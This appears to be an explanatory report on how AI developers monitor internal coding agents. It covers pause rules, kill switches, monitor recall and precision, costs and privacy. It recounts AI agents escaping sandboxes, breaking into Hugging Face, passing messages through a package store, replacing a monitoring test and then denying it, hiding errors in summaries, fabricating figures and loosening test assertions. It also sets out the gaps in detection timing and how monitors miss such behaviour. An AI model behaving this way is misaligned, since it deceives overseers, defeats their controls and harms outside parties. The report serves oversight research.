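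The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. In the invented evaluation, responders would have to prove that the agent hadn't reached the internet, and if the network logs were ambiguous after half an hour, the run would stop. This seems right for an escape, since an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time and a missed escape could harm other organisations.

Only alerts at P0, the top severity level, page OpenAI's Security team immediately, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI found that false alarms made it impractical to keep paging on around the clock for every workload, so a critical flag from an ordinary evaluation on a Saturday night may wait until Monday. OpenAI does not use paging for internal Codex, where employees' agents can reach real systems.

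The rule also depended on people to carry it out. In October, OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Some critical alerts could already pause a workload without waiting for a person, but the workload didn't always pause when a page went unanswered.

OpenAI announced a faster way to stop a run in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central service that every research job must register with:

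1. The job asks Control Room for an identifier. A job in which agents use a model must also be linked to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request, and the inference engine refuses all further output.

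The last step takes at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that saves the inference engine from querying Control Room every time. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the model, so a fault can't remove the control unnoticed. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code changes constantly and has many owners. But Control Room only stops the model from producing more text. A program the agent has already started would presumably keep running until someone shut it down.

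These figures give a rough idea of the total delay for a frontier training run. If checks happen every 30 minutes, as OpenAI intends, an agent that escapes just after one has 30 minutes until the next. Control Room adds 35 seconds, a page typically arrives within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and responders may take their full 30 minutes. In total, the agent could have about 76 minutes outside the sandbox. Most cases should be quicker, but the estimate explains why OpenAI still relies heavily on sandboxes during training.

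Flags also inform slower decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking them across reinforcement learning steps to see which behaviours are emerging. OpenAI uses the results, among other evidence, to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. A rise in loosened test assertions could matter here even if no single case justified an urgent alert.

### Blocking an action before it runs

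Every stage so far judges something the agent has already done. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an even slower earlier version of the system, which in March reviewed sessions after they had ended. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agent's tool use and reasoning, then sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can catch a loosened assertion in time for a maintainer to reject or revert the change, but it can't restore a deleted table of customer records.

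Codex Auto-Review is a reviewer that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, and OpenAI requires it for all internal Codex use. OpenAI already expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, and added specific instructions on keeping misalignment monitoring in place after the incidents it disclosed in October. Because paging is off for internal Codex, Auto-Review, the sandbox and permissions are probably the main automatic protections against harmful commands there.

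A blocking check is harder to do well in some respects, because it has to decide while the agent waits and can't take into account what the agent will do next. An upload to an outside address may be clearly wrong by itself, but a change to a test's tolerance may be wrong only given a request made hours earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that work for hours, days or weeks. After such a model took unwanted actions during limited internal use, OpenAI suspended access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring access.

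According to IT Brief New Zealand, that monitor can pause a session, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. The user knows what the task was meant to involve, information the monitor may lack. But the user also wants the task finished and may approve too quickly, whereas a security responder has less at stake in the result.

OpenAI notes that blocking also limits what researchers can learn about how a model would behave without the safeguard. If Auto-Review stops an upload, nobody finds out whether the agent would have sent one file or the whole codebase. This isn't a good reason to let dangerous actions through, but a fall in recorded incidents after a company introduces blocking is weak evidence that the model itself behaves better.

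### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic also monitors its internal coding agents in layers. Its *Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report* describes many of the monitoring systems, mainly in Appendix 8.4, according to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*. That page also reports that Anthropic gave David Rein of METR substantial access to test some of them for three weeks.

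Help Net Security summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on public disclosures. According to the analysis, Anthropic reviews sessions after they end, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. The software must therefore handle nearly every case without a person, and when people do review a case, their judgement depends on what the summary includes.

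The same analysis puts OpenAI's delay at about 30 minutes. The timing matters because a pull request can be merged before the review happens. In the invented example, the maintainer merged both rounding changes 42 minutes after the session. A warning at 30 minutes would have left 12 minutes to act on it, and a warning in a weekly batch would have come too late. Anthropic may well handle urgent cases faster than its weekly total suggests, but the total doesn't show how.

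A monitor can become outdated when the model it monitors is replaced. The new model behaves differently from its first day in use, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. Teams may also remove rules that have never flagged a real problem. Each removal may make sense on its own, but together they gradually reduce what the monitor can catch.

Google DeepMind has published work on the first stage of such a system, but for a different purpose. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares its method with a similar one from Anthropic. In both, activation probes screen the traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Both look for misuse, meaning a person who tries to get dangerous help from the model:

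| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help with cyberattacks |
| What the probes read | All of the model's layers | One middle layer |
| What the system judges | The request and the reply | The request only |

A system that judges only requests would reveal little about an agent that cheated on an honest request. The two methods show that developers can use probes at scale to screen for harmful requests, but not that probes can recognise an agent that exceeds its instructions. Neither method addresses whether training could teach a model to evade the probes.

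Google and Meta, which both use agents internally, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risks from such agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This was a one-month assessment, not a monitor that reads runs every day.

Customers of coding tools may have to assemble much of this monitoring themselves. Claude Code, for example, exports data that could feed a monitor, but the export doesn't evaluate the runs. A customer would have to add the reviewer, a process for investigating cases, and someone to respond to alerts.

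The clearest gap in the public record is who is responsible. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that published safety frameworks mention the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model without naming a person or team that holds it. One named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but they found none that would withdraw it. Companies may have settled this internally. OpenAI's August rule names the teams that must pause a run, but not who decides if they disagree.

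## What deployed monitors have caught and missed

Developers have published much more about how their monitors work than about what the monitors find. The closest thing to a published rate comes from a simulation on OpenAI's own coding tasks. Most of the other evidence consists of individual cases that OpenAI chose and described itself.

### 34 flags against 73

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs received a severity rating of 3 or higher (about one task in 1,600), compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (about one in 740). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally likely to receive such ratings, and the ratings were independent, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

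In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI explains how it builds these simulations. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. This allows a cleaner comparison than live traffic, where people give different models different work. For coding tasks, a separate language model makes up the tool outputs, using a snapshot of the repository and the calls and responses from the original session. The agent can run a command that wasn't run in that session and still get a plausible output.

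But a flag rate isn't a misbehaviour rate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. The two rates are related as follows:

flag rate = recall × share of bad runs + false-positive rate × share of good runs

The counts of 34 and 73 supply only the left-hand side. The share of bad runs depends on what one assumes about the monitor's errors, as these invented cases show:

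| Assumption about the monitor | Bad runs by Astra | Bad runs by Sol | Astra as a share of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 80% for both models, no false alarms | 43 | 91 | 47% |
| Recall of 80% for both models, 20 false alarms each | 18 | 66 | 26% |
| Recall of 40% for Astra and 80% for Sol, no false alarms | 85 | 91 | 93% |

Twenty false alarms in 54,218 tasks would change the result a great deal, even though a false-positive rate of under 0.04% would be far lower than that of any monitor in the previous sections. The last row is worrying because Astra's reasoning is shorter and less explicit than Sol's, so the monitor may well have missed more of its misbehaviour, though there is no evidence that recall fell by half.

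The agent may also behave differently in the simulation if inconsistencies in the invented tool outputs lead it to work out that the environment is artificial. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one would expect an agent to behave better when it suspects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the ranking of Astra above Sol is more trustworthy than either model's rate. Both rates also apply to the work of OpenAI's researchers, which may not resemble a shop's pricing code.

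### What the misbehaviour looks like

Most of the published detail comes from a series of reports that OpenAI began on 16 September 2026. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the series with six cases, and two more followed in October. The six came from a mixture of training, testing and ordinary use, and not all involved code. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises all of them. Sorted by type, the eight cases look like this:

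| What the agent or agents did | Test tampering | False or misleading report | Unauthorised access or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a test that required monitoring, then denied removing the monitor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kept monitoring alerts from reaching people | No | Yes, by omission | No |
| Altered its own working summaries to hide mistakes | No | Yes | No |
| Wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints | No | No | No |
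| Used an exposed key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files | No | No | Yes |
| Used a software repository as a message board | No | No | Yes |

Five of the eight cases involve a false or misleading report, and four involve unauthorised access or sharing. The false reports are harder to detect. A network log can show that a file was sent outside the organisation, but to recognise an invented earnings figure, a monitor has to check the tool outputs and find that none contained it.

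The altered summaries matter for how companies keep records, because after compaction a monitor that reads only the current context relies on the agent's own summary. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself to hide errors from the user and made up historical data to further cover its mistakes. A monitor would need the original transcript to discover this.

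Only one of the eight cases involves test tampering, but that is weak evidence of how common it is. OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish and have little reason to write up another loosened assertion. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Varghese, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, cites OpenAI's warning that the reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of frequency.

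OpenAI's reports on unexpected model behaviour don't necessarily show what monitors caught. Any employee can put a case forward, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the uploaded citation to October 2025, while OpenAI says it observed all of the first six incidents in the six months before the announcement. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the upload, though it may have meant "six months" loosely.

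### September: an alert within 15 minutes

The best-documented success for OpenAI's expanded system came in September 2026. During a training run, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been offline. Business Today gives the times:

- Within 15 minutes of the breach, the monitoring system flagged it.
- Three minutes after the alert, a person began to review it.
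- The training run was still under way, so the team could investigate while the evidence was fresh.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI. Eighteen minutes is much shorter than the plausible worst case of 76 minutes estimated in the previous section, but it's still long enough for an agent to send a file somewhere.

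This was also a favourable case for a monitor, because a reviewer that sees a successful connection can tell that the environment isn't offline without having to infer what the user wanted. The run shows that the alert and the human response can work together on a real escape, which no benchmark in this field tests. It doesn't show how the same system handles an agent that gives a plausible excuse for widening a tolerance.

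### July: eleven days without an alert from the misalignment monitors

The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where those monitors weren't running. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. Some tasks may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they had access to an internal software package store that could reach the internet.

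OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) goes back to early May, two months before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages in the package store, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
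| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise, closed the known routes and let evaluations resume |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No alert |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | No alert |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

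The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came eleven days after the renewed internet access. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before that alert.

Part of the problem came after detection. On 27 June, a tool raised a correct alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. They had found the central fact of the incident two weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A better monitor would have produced another alert, and people might not have treated it differently.

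Agents ran code on dozens of another company's servers, but the evaluation results alone would have revealed almost nothing about this break-in. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

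OpenAI could at least have used task completion rates to see where trouble was likely. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is consistent with the experiments on impossible coding tasks, where agents cheated heavily.

### The replay

OpenAI has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the July activity. In August, it said the system it was using by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In October, after expanding the system, it replayed the recorded behaviour and reported an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

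The result is believable because the agents were unusually explicit. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, then continued. A monitor that could read that reasoning had about as much evidence as a monitor ever gets. The replay is weaker evidence about later models, because GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

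A more basic problem is that the October replay may have tested monitors that had already been improved with the incident in mind. OpenAI says it specifically improved its monitor's recall on the types of behaviour involved for its review of the incident and the training behind it. The monitors in the replay probably inherited those improvements. If so, the replay would show that OpenAI had fixed a known gap, which is worth checking, but it wouldn't estimate recall on the next unfamiliar incident.

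The 30-minute figure also depends on which event it is measured from. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and at least one broke out of its sandbox on 9 July. The breach began on 11 July, so an alert shortly after the first internet access would have come about two days or more before it. The published lead of just over 30 hours fits the sandbox escape better. If it was measured from the escape, it leaves out roughly a day when agents were already online.

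An early alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule addresses the failure to stop a run after an alert, but it didn't exist on 27 June. Responders would probably have had enough time to act. The sandbox escape came on a Thursday night and the breach on a Saturday, so even responders who worked only office hours would have had Friday.

The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors raise. To find out, OpenAI would need to run the same monitors over all its evaluations from that week and report how many other urgent alerts they raised. The number matters because a team that receives forty urgent alerts will read each one less carefully than a team that receives only one.

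METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's earlier monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

### October: a replaced test

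In October, OpenAI reported that two agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the misalignment monitoring on work they had set up. It said one of them had replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the cases occurred on 3 and 6 October, and neither led to an attack on an outside service.

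The records were detailed enough to show how both agents considered whether the monitor should stay on and decided against it. In one case, the monitor kept recording findings, but no one received an alert. In the other, the agent reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor, then denied removing it when the user asked directly. According to Help Net Security, neither case received the top severity rating, P0, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and plans further experiments to find one.

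A check of the diff could have caught the replaced test without judging the agent's motives. As with the rounding bug, but with higher stakes, the agent changed what the test required, and the suite passed. The original test would have failed if an automatic check had run it against the new code. A rule requiring human approval for changes to existing tests would also have brought the edit to someone's attention. A reviewer who compared the agent's denial with the diff would have seen that the denial was false.

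The other case is harder for a diff audit because the agent was building something new, so there may have been no earlier test to run. A model could still have compared the change with the researcher's request, which didn't ask for fewer safety alerts. But the agent had an argument for its reading of the request, and models that review code sometimes accept such arguments. A fixed requirement that every new workload pass a monitoring check before it starts would be more dependable, if the agent can't edit the check.

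### Finding the runs that nobody flagged

All of these failures left evidence that somebody eventually found. In July, no misalignment monitor was running. In June, people received an alert and let the run continue. In October, the ratings were too low to trigger an immediate response. But in the most ordinary kind of miss, a monitor rates a bad run as good, and nothing prompts an investigation. A company has to search for such runs deliberately, and each search method misses some kinds of them.

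**User reports** take the least effort to collect. The user knows what the request meant, which a monitor often has to guess. Users' reactions can also reveal problems when they don't file a complaint. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which models search past ChatGPT conversations for moments when the user's mood worsened, then consider whether something the assistant did could explain it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain the kind of problem OpenAI was looking for. The method covers only users whose settings allow this use of their data.

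People complain only about the failures they notice, though. The developer whose agent loosened the assertion saw 214 passing tests and a message that the bug was fixed, so had no reason to complain. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports of their work. With such models, complaints could fall even if the number of failures stayed the same.

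**Random audits** closely examine a random selection of runs that the monitor passed, so they don't depend on anybody noticing a problem first. OpenAI's random 5% sample, which NDTV Profit describes, is a partial version. It can show what the activation probes miss, but not what the reviewer model misses, because that model makes the next decision. To measure the whole system, people would have to read runs that every stage had cleared, and serious cases are so rare that the sample would need to be very large. Even then, an auditor reading a million-character transcript may overlook the same command that the monitor overlooked.

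**Replays** run a new monitor over old records. Replaying everything is more informative than replaying only a known incident, which tests the monitor on a case that people have already solved. When OpenAI went back over a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July incident, it found that attempts to probe the environment for hidden files and weaknesses had become more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI could discover this only because it had kept the transcripts, which is a good reason to store more than the monitor seems to need at the time. But a replay finds only what the new monitor can recognise, and it can't recover reasoning or network activity that nobody recorded.

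**Planted cases** are the most direct way to measure recall, because the tester knows what the monitor should catch. Researchers can insert a hack into a real transcript, as HackBench does, or create conditions in which an agent is likely to misbehave. OpenAI creates such conditions with auditor agents, which modify a task, observe the response and adjust their next attempt. These auditors have led models to use other people's credentials, remove validation checks that blocked progress, try to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricate replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards detect and contain each behaviour.

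Recall measured on planted cases covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought to plant. A monitor could catch 95% of planted test edits and still miss a shortcut that no tester imagined. Agents that suspect a test may also behave or write differently, which could make a staged case easier or harder to catch than a spontaneous one. Companies could make more use of planted cases by adding a few to the live system unannounced, which would test the people as well as the software. A drill like this in June might have revealed that a run could continue after a correct alert.

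Comparing the bad runs found by two methods can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that, over a month, a monitor finds 40 confirmed bad runs and users independently report 15, 10 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught two thirds of the runs users reported. If it caught the same share of all bad runs, the total would be 40 × 15 ÷ 10 = 60. The two lists contain 45 different runs, so about 15 would remain undiscovered.

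The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a run more likely to be on the other. In practice, monitors and users are both likely to notice a deleted database and to miss a well-hidden special case. This makes the overlap between the lists larger than it would be if the assumption held, so the true number of undiscovered runs is higher than 15.

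## What monitoring costs

A company has to read more runs to find more of the ones its monitors missed, which takes computing power and staff time. The clearest public figure for the computing power is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered, meaning the computation the monitored agents' models performed to read input and generate output. At that rate, monitoring $100 of inference costs about another $20.

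### What the 20% covers

The percentage applies only to work that OpenAI monitors, which in August meant the training, evaluations and Astra use covered by its new requirement. If this work made up half of OpenAI's inference, monitoring would add 10% to the total. Nobody outside the company can calculate the actual increase because OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Reinforcement learning also uses computation to update the model, which isn't inference, so monitoring should add less than 20% to the total computation in a training run.

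OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but gives no range or reasons. Rereading may be one reason. If a monitor checks a ten-hour run every 30 minutes and starts from the beginning each time, its 20 checks add up to reading the full transcript 10.5 times, assuming the transcript grows steadily. A monitor that reads only the new part at each check reads the transcript once, but it may miss that a loosened tolerance contradicts a request from six hours earlier.

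The estimate doesn't include the extra cost of choosing an agent that reasons longer because such agents are easier to monitor. It also doesn't include any damage to the agent's reasoning if training uses the monitor's verdicts.

### The expected cost of one run

OpenAI's layered design saves money by running its expensive stages on few runs. The expected monitoring cost per run is:

C = c₀ + [f + s(1 − f)](c₁ + g c₂)

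| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Expected cost of monitoring one run |
| c₀ | Cost of the first screen, which covers every run |
| f | Share of runs that the screen flags |
| s | Share of unflagged runs that the system picks at random for review |
| c₁ | Cost of having the reviewer model read one run |
| g | Share of reviewed runs that the reviewer sends to an investigator |
| c₂ | Cost of one investigation |

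The reviewer reads the flagged share of runs, f, plus a share s of the remaining 1 − f. Each review costs c₁, and a fraction g of reviews leads to an investigation that costs c₂. If the screen flags 2% of runs and the system randomly samples 5% of the rest, the reviewer reads 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.9% of runs. The 5% is OpenAI's figure, but the 2% is an assumption. The random sample accounts for 4.9 of the 6.9 percentage points, so most of the runs the reviewer reads were not flagged.

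Monitoring of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning has no screen, so it doesn't get this saving. Without one, c₀ is zero and the formula becomes c₁ + g c₂. The next table compares the two arrangements, with each cost as a percentage of the agent's own inference cost. The figures are invented, and chosen so that reviewing everything costs 20%.

| | Screen first | Review everything |
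|---|---|---|
| Screen (c₀) | 1% | None |
| Share of runs reviewed | 6.9% | 100% |
| One review (c₁) | 18% | 18% |
| Share of reviews that lead to an investigation (g) | 10% | 1% |
| One investigation (c₂) | 200% | 200% |
| Expected cost per run (C) | 3.6% | 20% |

The value of g is higher in the middle column because the work the screen passes to the reviewer is more suspicious on average. A company's average cost could therefore be almost anywhere between the two totals, depending on how much of its work skips the screen.

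### What false alarms do to the workload

Every flag also needs an investigation. Suppose 0.1% of a million runs are bad, roughly the rate at which GPT-6 Astra received serious flags in OpenAI's simulation. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 bad runs and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. About 8.7% of its flags (950 of 10,940) would be correct.

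A second monitor, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, could then read the flagged runs. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps about 903 bad runs and 500 good ones, and precision rises to about 64%. It also misses about 47 more bad runs, which lowers overall recall to about 90%.

The improvement is easier to follow in odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that a run is bad are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 95 for the first monitor and 19 for the second:

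1/999 × 95 × 19 ≈ 1.81, and 1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

The factor of 19 holds only if the errors are independent, and two models may well find the same good run suspicious. Suppose the shop decides to round half-cents down, and an agent correctly changes the expected value in the test from 2.68 to 2.67. To a monitor that doesn't know about the decision, this looks like test tampering, and a second monitor with the same information will probably agree. Precision falls quickly as such agreement becomes more common:

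| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 500 | 64% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 31% |
| 40% | 3,996 | 18% |

Correlation between the monitors can also help a little. If the first monitor catches mainly blatant cases, the second may keep more than 95% of them because they are easy to detect. But the false alarms matter more here, since they outnumber these cases ten to one. Giving the second monitor different evidence, such as network logs or the result of running the original tests, should reduce the overlap in errors more than rewording its prompt would.

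Staff time depends heavily on the second monitor. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 1,820 hours to review 10,940 flags, but about 234 hours to review the 1,402 left after the second monitor, assuming the two monitors are independent. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's reviewers handle about thirty summaries a week. At that pace, 1,402 flags would take 47 weeks and 10,940 would take seven years.

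### What a clean sample can establish

These calculations take recall as given, but a company has to estimate it, and one way is to have people read a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose they read n runs and find nothing bad. If the true share of bad runs is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

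Under the statistical rule of three, 300 clean runs are consistent with bad runs making up as much as about 1% of all runs, and 3,000 clean runs with up to about 0.1%.

The first monitor in the example leaves 989,060 runs unflagged, so a bound of 0.1% allows for up to 989 missed bad runs. Since the monitor caught 950, its recall could be as low as 49%. Carefully reading 3,000 unflagged runs and finding no bad ones is therefore not enough to tell a monitor that catches 95% of bad runs from one that catches half. If 30,000 readings turned up no bad runs, the worst case would be about 99 missed runs and a recall of about 91%. At ten minutes each, those readings would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years.

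Even this bound assumes that the readers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles to about 6/n. The bound also applies only to the period and model sampled. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may require prolonged observation, which is difficult when a company replaces its agent every few months. A company can make better use of the same reading hours by sampling more heavily from risky runs, such as those that changed existing tests or used the network, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

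### Delay and human attention

A correct flag can still come too late to be useful. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied this problem for coding agents inside a generic AI laboratory. This is the analysis from Oxford, SaferAI and two independent researchers that found no one named as having the power to pause a model. They reconstructed the laboratory from public documents and applied methods for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part fails. They didn't observe any company at work, so the analysis identifies plausible problems without measuring how often they occur.

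In their model, the decision to merge a change depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's standing rules and the monitor's risk score. Since the score may arrive too late for that decision, a company could make every merge wait for it. If each review took 30 minutes, ten changes that each depend on the one before would take five extra hours. A faster compromise is to let changes merge at once but hold the release until the scores arrive. This leaves time to fix a loosened assertion before release, but it doesn't help if a command has already deleted data.

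Delays can also have causes other than a late score. Carlucci and colleagues traced how an order to stop an agent could arrive too late. One cause was a warning held up on its way to the people in charge. Another was a company that had the warning but took too long to approve a response, which a faster monitor would not fix.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI monitors training asynchronously, so training can continue during investigations. The company did pause reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment, and in mid-August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI describes the cost and delay of its new security standards as "great" but gives no figure. Monitoring accounts for only part of that cost and delay,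 because although OpenAI also used the pause to expand monitoring, much of the work concerned containment.

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently, and they expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. In the rounding example, someone who has just read "fixes the rounding bug by correcting an over-strict test" will probably find a two-cent tolerance more reasonable than someone who sees only the changed line. A company could have reviewers read the diff and write down what it does before they open the explanation. This would add minutes to the review of every change, and Carlucci and colleagues don't measure how many bad changes it would stop.

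A monitor that hasn't been updated for a new model also takes up more of people's time. If the new agent writes or works differently enough to raise the first monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, a million runs will produce 29,970 false flags instead of 9,990, and precision will drop from 8.7% to about 3%. The team then has to label fresh runs and reset the threshold. Until it does, the same number of people have to review about three times as many flags. The team may well raise the threshold just to get through the queue, before it knows what the new model's misbehaviour looks like.

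Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower problem. An agent's code and tests become part of the codebase. The agent reads them as context for its next task, and reviewers treat them as normal. If the agent tends to write loose tolerances, after a year a loose tolerance will look like the house style. Their method assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so an agent that did could cause problems not on their list.

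### Privacy, secrets and retention

A monitor that reads whole runs also reads whatever people typed into them. According to Tarre, OpenAI's internal monitor covers standard internal deployments, so a model reads nearly everyone's sessions, and colleagues read a few. How many they read depends on the monitor's precision, the share of flagged sessions that are actually bad. At 8.7% precision, reviewers open more than ten innocent sessions for every bad one, and at 64% they open about one for every two bad ones. A second monitor that raises precision therefore protects employees' privacy and saves reviewers' time, although it means another model reads the flagged sessions.

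Transcripts can reveal how long an employee took on a task, which basic questions they asked and what they tried before it worked. A manager could easily use a safety log to judge performance. The company should rule this out before it starts collecting transcripts, and keep the log where line managers can't open it. The law may require some of this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes and doesn't allow companies to keep it in identifiable form for longer than they need it. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Without these limits, employees may distrust the log and do their work through a personal account that no monitor covers.

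Monitoring can also expose passwords and access keys. An agent debugging a database connection may print the password, which then appears in the transcript. If the company exports full transcripts and sends them to an outside supplier's model, the password could end up in three more places. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed credentials they had found, and an attacker could search a store of old transcripts for more.

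Software can remove secrets before a transcript leaves the developer's machine, but blanking them all out destroys evidence. Detecting that an agent used a colleague's key without permission, for example, requires matching the key in a command to the key in an earlier file. Replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "key 7", makes that match possible. Filters will miss secrets in unusual formats, so the company also needs a quick way to cancel any key that turns up in a log.

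Storage is cheap. The largest coding session described earlier took up about 300 MB. A thousand sessions of that size every month, each kept for a year, would occupy 3.6 TB, which costs about $72 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The bigger problem with long retention is that a thief or a careless colleague could reach more sensitive material.

Short retention carries a different risk. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so the transcript could be gone before the shop noticed the missing cents in its quarterly accounts. A sensible policy would keep every transcript for a few months, keep flagged and randomly sampled ones for longer, and then retain only the diff, the test results and the monitor's verdict.

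Transcripts can't be deleted from the write-once storage that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend. One solution is to encrypt each transcript with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, so that the encrypted file remains but nobody can read it.

Removing names helps when a company reuses old sessions for research, as OpenAI does with de-identified conversations in its simulations. It helps less in an investigation, where someone eventually has to ask the developer what the request meant. A company can use pseudonyms in the log and give the list of real names to someone outside the review team.

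### A laboratory and an ordinary firm

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day. If the 20% estimate held for that work, monitoring would add about $120 a day per researcher. A laboratory has unusually strong reasons to spend that much, because its agents work on the systems that train and test future models. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson described monitoring as an internal research cost that the company won't pass on to customers.

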